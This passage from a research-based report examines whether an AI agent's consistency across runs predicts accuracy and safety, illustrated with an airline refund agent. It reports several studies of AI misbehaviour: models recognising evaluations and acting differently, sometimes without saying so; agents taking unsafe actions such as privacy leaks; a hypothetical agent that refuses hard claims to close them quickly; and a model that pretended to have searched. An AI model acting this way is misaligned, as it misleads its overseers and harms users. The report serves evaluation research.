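Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration broke down with step-by-step reasoning, which makes the answer hard to predict, and with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), over-confidence is a structural result of rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, because this training pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. A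 refund agent would normally run on a model with this later training and reason before it decides, so the airline shouldn't assume that the agent's agreement rate equals its accuracy.

To test whether its own agent is calibrated, the airline would need the correct rulings, and with those it could measure the error rate directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular for this reason. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, so the estimate becomes less trustworthy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels in the final version of their paper, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when new data resemble the training data.

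### Self-consistent errors

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a system gives every time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. The test is slightly lenient, because a wrong answer that the model gives only 95% of the time still has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

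They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The larger models were therefore more accurate, but repeating the questions would have exposed a smaller share of their errors.

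Tan and colleagues then tested methods for spotting wrong answers, which they scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions.

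| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between samples, was no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, and often worse. By definition, a self-consistent error barely varies between samples, while some correct answers do vary, so the method often rates the correct answer as more likely to be wrong.

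A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the numbers inside a model as it processes them, did much better. This means a model's internal states contain some information about self-consistent errors that its answers don't show. But a probe needs training examples that someone has marked as right or wrong, and it needs access to the inside of the model, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

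### Tests on newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer ones. It compares how often a model repeats its most common answer with whether that answer is right. In the main part, 53 participants from a graduate course ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on two sets of hard questions, drawing 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The sets were GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

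Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59 (a perfect match would be 1). GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA but no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate, and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. The gap between the two models is uncertain because the test had so few questions.

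These error rates shouldn't be carried over to refunds. GPQA is hard by design, and Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few of its questions. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same on only 35% of questions.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing the same Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning stage. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of competition maths problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

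Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Even with reasoning on, agreement separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on those maths problems and 0.81 to 0.83 on other question sets. This is compatible with the near-chance results of Tan and colleagues, which cover only self-consistent errors, while Althoubi's figures cover all errors. It is also compatible with Ding's high error rates, because AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. If nearly every answer has high agreement, a fixed cut-off still lets most of the wrong ones through.

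Agreement can also be the best available signal of correctness. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence averages about 99%, so it is nearly useless as a signal. Agreement among five samples beat the best signal that takes less compute by 0.19 in AUROC on factual questions and by 0.11 on maths problems.

These results all concern one model's answers, so they bear mainly on decision gates. A system gate may also lead an organisation to choose the more consistent of two models, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that choice. It compares how consistently models apply medical concepts with how prone they are to known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to the mistakes. Within a single model,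 consistency on a concept didn't predict where the model would make them. The link between consistency and vulnerability is only a correlation across models, but it makes sense that the more consistent of two equally accurate models would repeat more of its errors.

### Checking with a second model

When a model always repeats the same error, a second model may answer differently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore added a second model's internal states to their probe, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test. The gain was largest when the second model was bigger and came from a different family.

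*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a check that takes less compute and needs no training. A second model reads the first model's answer and computes how likely it would have been to write the same words itself. In one example, Llama-3-8B incorrectly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this check had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For some pairs of models on TriviaQA, however, the first model's own uncertainty predicted correctness better.

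A larger panel can do better. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 maths problems. The genuine errors among the six came from tendencies the models shared. On one chemistry question, all four gave the energy per mole, as is conventional, but the answer key gave it per gram.

Other evidence is much less favourable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 models and also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

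Models also agreed on wrong answers in tests of law and medicine. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. Most of the systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, and all seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray.

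These figures don't contradict the 9.6% overlap, because they measure something different. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right. The 87% figure counts only models that got the question wrong. Trivia questions also have many more possible wrong answers than four-option questions, which have only three.

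Ding's results allow a fairer comparison. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Chance would give about five. GPT-4.1 also shared ten wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and six with Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, in line with its overall accuracy, then Haiku and Sonnet each gave the same wrong answer on roughly 40% of the questions it missed, and Opus on about a quarter. The sample is small, but even Opus's share is more than twice 9.6%.

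Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 10% of invalid claims and a second model wrongly approves 5%. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 0.5% of invalid claims. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that rate to 2.9% and 2.2% respectively. Choosing a model from another family therefore helps a little in this example, but the rate is still more than four times as high as it would be if errors were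 independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, the benefit was small and unreliable. Mixing families lowered the corresponding rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Agreement between different models has the same problem, because their errors are also correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average error correlation ρ are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Human annotators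 also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. On GPQA questions without answer options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7%. A vote that can only choose among the models' answers can't get these questions right. A disagreement check could still catch some of the errors, because models that are all wrong may give different wrong answers. For an airline that only wants to know which claims to send to a clerk, Chen's figures are therefore an upper limit on how often the whole pool would agree on a wrong answer.

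### A decision gate at work

A decision gate uses what machine-learning researchers call selective prediction, in which a system answers only when some measure of confidence is high enough. Its performance is described by coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

Suppose the airline receives 1,000 claims, and its agent rules on each one five times. On 860 claims the agent is always right, and on 40 it is always wrong, perhaps because it misreads one clause of the policy. On the other 100, each run has a 70% chance of being right. With a single run per claim, the agent would make 40 + 30 = 70 errors. The gate lets the agent act only if all five rulings match. On each of those 100 claims, the chance that all five are right is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 16.8%, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.2%.

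| Agent's record on the claim | Claims | Handled correctly | Handled wrongly | Sent to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 860 | 860 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 70% of runs | 100 | 17 | 0 | 83 |
| Always wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 877 | 40 | 83 |

The agent handles 917 claims, so coverage is 91.7%, and it gets 40 of them wrong, a selective risk of 4.4%. If the clerk rules correctly, the gate prevents all 30 errors that came from variation. The 40 self-consistent errors would get through even if the gate required 50 matching rulings out of 50. Requiring only four out of five would cut the clerk's load from 83 claims to 44 and let through about three more errors.

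In practice, the split between the two kinds of error can be much worse. The next table applies a gate to the rates Ding measured on GPQA, scaled to 1,000 questions and rounded. The gate accepts the model's most common answer if at least 80% of its samples give that answer, and otherwise sends the question to a person.

| Model | Handled by the model | Of these, wrong | Wrong answers sent to a person | Right answers sent to a person |
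|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 590 | 165 | 255 | 155 |
| GPT-4.1 | 770 | 370 | 150 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 880 | 315 | 105 | 15 |

The gate catches 61% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors but only 29% of GPT-4.1's and 25% of Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more consistent and need less human help. A manager who saw only how many cases reached a person would probably prefer Claude Opus 4.7, even though it makes about as many errors in total as GPT-4.1-mini and many more of them get past the gate.

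Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms, which used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 with no loss of accuracy. Ding also simulated sending uncertain cases to a larger, more consistent model. Accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% from using the mid-sized model for everything. Uncertain cases should go to a person or system that is better at them, which isn't necessarily the most consistent model.

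A second model can catch some of the 40 self-consistent errors in the refund example. Assume that it disagrees with 5% of the agent's correct rulings and that the airline sends every disagreement to the clerk. If the second model shares 10% of the self-consistent errors, close to the overlap that Tan and colleagues found, four wrong rulings get through, the clerk sees 163 claims, and the selective risk is 0.5%. If it shares 40%, as the estimate from Ding's data suggests for two of the Claude models, 16 get through, the clerk sees 151, and the selective risk is 1.9%. The clerk's load would be only slightly lighter in the worse case, so the airline would have to check a sample of the agreed rulings against the policy to tell which case it was in.

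Some designs don't rely on agreement. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit that runs two model configurations over the same material. Disagreements are queued for review, but a case can't be closed just because the configurations agree, since both may make the same mistake or rely on the same incomplete source. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for comparing models on a specific application, also treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. Its researchers found their first unnoticed wrong translation when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, disagreed with the first model. With this approach, the airline would use disagreement to decide which claims the clerk checks first, and a person would still sign off the rest. That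 is safer than the gate, but it gives up most of the independence the gate was supposed to grant.

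## Whether consistency predicts safety

An agent can do a task correctly and still cause harm. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who asks an agent to book a meeting about an employee's performance plan. If the agent books the right room at the right time but writes the reason in a calendar the whole company can read, it has completed the task but violated the employee's privacy. Some errors, on the other hand, are fairly harmless. If the refund agent refuses a valid $40 claim, the customer can appeal, but if it sends $4,000 to the wrong account, the airline may never get the money back.

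The expected harm from a claim is the chance that the agent goes wrong, times the chance that nobody catches the error in time, times the damage the error would do. A consistency score contains no information about the damage. Consistency does affect how easily people can catch errors, but higher consistency sometimes makes them harder to catch, contrary to the assumption behind a consistency threshold.

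### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose the airline is choosing between two agents that each get 10% of rulings wrong. Agent A is always wrong on the same tenth of claims and always right on the others. Agent B has a 10% chance of getting each claim wrong. Under the Princeton formula, A scores 1 for outcome consistency and B scores 0.64, so A passes a threshold of 0.8 and B fails it.

The airline could greatly improve B, but not A, by running it three times on each claim and taking the majority ruling. B's majority is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

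| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Error rate, single run | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate, majority of three | 10% | 2.8% |
| Error rate, majority of five | 10% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a wrongly refused customer succeeds on a second try | 0% | 90% |

There is still a good case for preferring A. A test on 200 old claims would find about 20 wrong rulings from either agent. A's might all involve cancellations for illness, because it misreads one clause of the policy. The airline could then send every illness claim to the clerk and let A handle the rest without error. B's wrong rulings would have no such pattern. Voting also works only for actions the agent can repeat without consequences. It can rule on a claim three times, but it can't send a payment three times and keep the majority result.

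The airline can isolate A's failures only if they share a feature that someone can recognise in advance, and if it has the correct rulings to compare them with. Until it finds the pattern, A refuses every customer who cancelled because of illness, however often they ask. A fraudster who submits the same invalid claim to B seven times has a 52% chance of getting it approved at least once. With A, most invalid claims never succeed, but anyone who discovers a clause A misreads in the customer's favour gets paid every time.

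Real agents seem to behave a good deal like A. In Mehta's experiment, a majority vote over three runs raised the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent's accuracy from 81.5% to only 82.2%. If that agent had failed like B, with the same chance of error on every question, the vote would have raised its accuracy to about 91%. The other three models gained between 0.1 and 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a bad path. Claude was more consistent than Llama, and its errors were harder to remove by voting. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where its runs took at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama's.

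### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Statisticians divide error into bias, a steady tendency to the same mistake, and variance, the scatter from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They write

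error = bias² + variance

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, with both added up over all the questions in a set. At 0, every error is systematic. At 1, every error comes from variation between runs.

For a task that each run either passes or fails, a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. If the success rate is *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Agent B's error of 0.10 consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Agent A's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

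The Princeton formula includes only the variance. Multiplying it out gives (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the variance, and a gate based on this score ignores bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions (GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge), real software problems graded by automated tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They used squared error for the coding tasks, as above, and a version based on the probabilities given to each option for multiple choice. Other versions gave similar patterns.

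Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. On every task and for every model, error-incoherence rose with length. Questions that take longer are also harder, so the researchers then compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers call the link with length their most robust finding.

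The effect of model size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias, as would be the case for agents A and B.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Althoubi's result that reasoning concentrates errors on the same wrong answer. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared questions and runs that happened to need more or less of it. When they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which fits Althoubi's result.

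The link with length means that a gate that tests the agent on short, simple claims will probably overstate how consistent it will be on long disputes. A consistency gate screens for failures from variance, which Hägele and colleagues compare to industrial accidents, but not for failures from bias, such as steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Suppose a developer rewarded the refund agent for closing claims quickly, and it learned to refuse any claim that would take long to check. It would refuse such claims on every run and get a perfect consistency score. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

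### Objections to the hot mess result

Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that it uses a narrow technical sense of "incoherence" to draw conclusions about the ordinary sense. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a system with very small variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, though it rarely fails. RobertM also disputes the emphasis on model size. In most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger, and for Google's Gemma 3 models it fell on four of five groups of questions.

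The paper's team agreed with some of these points, replying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website still says "incoherence", while the later version says "error-incoherence".

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every claim is very consistent (outcome consistency of 0.96), but nearly all of its few errors are incoherent (error-incoherence of 0.99). A gate that required low error-incoherence would reject this agent and admit one that fails every claim in the same way.

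*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a further problem with the multiple-choice version of the measure. When each run gives a single answer and the most common answer is right, the formula counts nearly all of the question's error as variance. Error-incoherence is then about 1 whether the model is right in 51% of runs or 99%, so it can't distinguish a model that rarely gets the question wrong from one that does so about half the time. If the model is right in 49% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 51%, the figure drops only to about 0.96.

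The finding about length may be due to the questions rather than the models. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one can. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, even with difficulty held fixed. The correlation would remain, but it would be little evidence of how models fail in general.

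*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that incoherence has three causes. An agent may lose track of a safety rule it read thousands of words earlier, it may fail to look up information it could have found with one tool call, or its training may have given it the wrong priorities for the situation. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the incoherence, and proposes repeating the rule just before the agent acts to see whether the failure disappears. An airline can use a gate without settling this question, but if its agent fails, it would want to know which repair to try.

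These objections weaken the paper's forecast of how future systems will fail, especially the part about model size. They don't affect the explanation of why a gate misses wrong goals, which follows from the algebra.

### Consistency and safety across models

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, safety generally improved with model size, but consistency did not. To measure safety, they had a language model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had broken a constraint and how seriously.

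Princeton's tracker scores all 15 agents on consistency and safety. The table shows rank correlations calculated from the tracker's scores, where 1 means that two measures rank the agents in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall consistency and safety | 0.37 |
| Outcome consistency and safety | 0.40 |
| Accuracy and safety | 0.85 |
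| Overall consistency and accuracy | 0.57 |
| Overall consistency and safety, with accuracy held fixed | −0.28 |

More consistent agents are somewhat safer, but accuracy predicts safety much better. After accounting for accuracy, these data show no detectable link between consistency and safety. With only 15 agents, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the true value behind the −0.28 could easily be zero. The best public comparison therefore doesn't support using consistency in place of a safety test, though it also doesn't show that consistency and safety are unrelated.

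Accuracy correlates highly with safety partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues define safety. The most common violation in the airline tasks is a wrong charge or refund, which also tends to make the agent fail the task. A safety score based only on privacy breaches might correlate less with accuracy.

If the airline had required an outcome consistency of 0.75, five of the 15 agents would have passed. Four of them have safety scores between 0.97 and 1.00, but the fifth, Claude 3 Haiku, has the lowest safety score of any agent, 0.77, and broke at least one constraint on about a third of tasks. Three of the ten agents that would have failed have safety scores of 0.98. The airline would have excluded Claude 3 Haiku if it had also checked accuracy, which averages 16.7% for that agent.

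BARC-Bench measures how consistently agents behave safely. Its 110 tasks are ordinary office requests in which an agent could take a harmful action. Each agent tried every task five times, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent did no harm, even if it stopped to ask for clarification. The third column is derived by subtraction from the published figures for tasks with at least one safe attempt.

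| Model | Safe on all five attempts | Unsafe on all five attempts | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 53.6% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |

Gemini behaved the same way on all five attempts at 77% of tasks, but on most of those tasks it was unsafe every time. It would still rank above DeepSeek, which was consistent on 57% of tasks, under a gate based only on consistency. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts at 72.7% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 37.3%. Li and colleagues chose tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually did something unsafe, so these rates don't carry over to everyday work. But requiring safe behavior on all five attempts suits a gate better than a plain consistency score does, because an agent that causes the same harm every time can't pass.

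### Common causes

Consistency can accompany safety without contributing to it. Easy tasks, for example, make agents both consistent and correct. In Mehta's experiment, agents were right on 82% to 87% of the questions where ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions. Agents were right on only 41% to 65% of the questions where ten runs produced four or more.

Mehta then controlled for difficulty, measured by how often all four models got a question right. The link between varied behaviour and wrong answers stayed fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro, with a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and correctness. The correlation shrank to −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta thinks Claude's results varied too little to show a link, since it was consistent and right on 68% of questions. Difficulty seems to explain most but not all of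 the original pattern. The experiment measured correctness rather than harm.

Training may play the same role in comparisons of whole agents. Training a model intensively to follow written rules could make it both more consistent and safer. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models for safety and calibration but not for consistency, which would explain why safety has improved so much more than consistency.

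Consistency can still be a useful predictor of safety when both have a common cause. It stops being useful when someone changes consistency without changing that cause, for example by removing the randomness from the refund agent's runs.

Variation between runs directly affects safety testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in one run and comply with it in another. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three samples for each. Safety tests therefore need repeated runs even if a consistency score doesn't predict safety.

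### What a pass is worth

Even if consistency predicts safety to some extent, the value of a pass depends on how many unsafe agents also pass. Suppose 1,000 agents apply for more autonomy, 20% of them are unsafe, and 90% of the safe agents and 60% of the unsafe ones meet the consistency threshold. Then 840 agents pass, and 120 of them, or about 14%, are unsafe.

| | Candidates | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
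| Safe | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
| Share unsafe | 20% | 14% | 50% |

In this example, one in five agents is unsafe. The share is one in seven among agents that pass the test and half among those that fail. A pass is therefore real but weak evidence that an agent is safe, while a fail is stronger evidence that it is unsafe. This makes the test more useful for deciding to keep the clerk after a fail than for deciding to remove the clerk after a pass.

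The pass rate among unsafe agents matters most. If the gate passed 10% of them, unsafe agents would make up 2.7% of those admitted. If it passed 90%, the same rate as for safe agents, their share would stay at 20%. If most unsafe agents made errors consistently, as agent A does, the gate might pass 95% of them. Their share would then rise to 21%, slightly worse than if the airline chose agents at random.

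Nobody knows these rates for real agents, and the Princeton scores allow only a rough guess. If a safety score of at least 0.95 counts as safe, 11 of the 15 agents are safe. The 0.75 consistency threshold passes four of those 11 (36%) and one of the other four (25%). Those pass rates differ by about the same ratio as 90% and 60%. But moving a single agent from one group to the other would change this result, and so would a different definition of safe.

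### Behaviour in tests and in use

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in use as it did in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world behaviour and that models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere.

One reason for the gap is that models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

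A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test settings, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought this up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

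Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. But the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model correctly guessed that it was in a test and still carried out the unsafe instruction. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some tasks look like tests wherever they occur. If a real high-stakes request would raise the same suspicion, a test that uses it may still represent real use fairly well.

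Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. An agent that is more careful whenever it detects a test will be more careful in all five runs, so the runs will agree. Passing the gate therefore doesn't show the airline that the agent will behave the same way when it handles real refunds.

Williams and colleagues tried to close the gap by building the test from real conversations. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. Signs of test awareness then appeared at rates close to those in real traffic. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

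The method still made large errors. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the gap more to differences between the simulation software and the software that serves real users than to changes in what users ask. An airline that replays old claims would likewise need to reproduce its booking system and payment tools accurately.

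### A study that could decide

The airline could test whether consistency predicts safety or only accompanies it by running a forecasting study and then an experiment. For the forecasting study, it would build about 60 refund-desk agents with different models, instructions and tools. Before any agent handled a live claim, testers would measure each agent's consistency and accuracy on past claims and count its violations in a separate safety test.

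The researchers would then make two forecasts of how much harm each agent would do, one using accuracy and the safety test, and the other using those plus consistency. They would record both before seeing any outcomes. Williams and colleagues similarly froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real-world measurements that would test them.

Their results also show why the simpler forecast is essential. Despite the high correlation, their method did no better on average for GPT-5.4 than assuming each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. A consistency score could likewise look impressive by itself but add nothing to what the airline already knows.

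Next, all 60 agents would rule on the same live claims while clerks decided what the airline actually paid. Using the same claims keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison, and using live ones gives the agents fewer signs that they are being tested. Because clerks make the final decisions, the airline can also include agents with low consistency scores. A study limited to agents that had met a consistency threshold couldn't show how the rejected ones would have behaved.

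Reviewers who didn't know the consistency scores would grade the harm each agent's ruling would have done, by amount and by how easily the airline could have reversed it. If the forecast that included consistency came closer to these grades than the one that didn't, consistency would predict safety beyond the other measures. Otherwise, any correlation between consistency and safety would come through accuracy or the safety test. If several low scorers did no more harm than the high scorers, consistency would not be necessary for this job.

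The experiment would test whether raising consistency makes an agent safer. The airline would randomly assign each claim to one of three versions of the same agent. The first would use ordinary sampling, the second would remove the randomness, and the third would take a majority vote over three sampled runs. If harm stayed the same without the randomness but fell with voting, the benefit of voting would come from removing errors and not from repeatability.

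Sixty agents is close to the minimum, because by a standard approximation researchers need about 55 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, the value in the Princeton data. Agents built on the same model also share many failures, so 60 agents built on five models would provide much less evidence than 60 unrelated ones.

As long as clerks control the payments, the agents never deal with the results of their own decisions, such as an angry customer or a payment that bounces. In a final stage, the airline could let some of the most and least consistent agents pay small claims themselves, with a cap on the total, and check whether the forecasts still hold.

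## How a threshold is set and how much testing it takes

The outcome consistency of 0.75 used above to sort the Princeton agents was an arbitrary threshold. To choose a better one, the airline has to decide how much harm it will accept and calculate from that how often the agent may fail.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

Suppose the airline handles 100,000 claims a year and will accept $200,000 a year in losses from wrong payments, or $2 per claim. If *L* is the loss it accepts per claim, *D* the damage from one failure and *u* the chance that nobody catches the failure in time, the tolerable failure rate is

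*f* = *L* / (*u* × *D*)

If a wrong payment is typically $400 and staff recover half of them, *f* is 2/(0.5 × 400), or 1%. For $4,000 refunds with the same $2 allowance per claim and the same recovery rate, *f* is 0.1%. If the $4,000 goes to a stranger's account and staff can't recover it, *f* is 0.05%. The same agent therefore needs different thresholds for different actions.

The formula gives a sound threshold only if it counts the right harms. An airline saves money when its agent refuses a valid claim, so a calculation based only on the airline's losses would put no limit on wrong refusals. It has to include the customer's loss as well.

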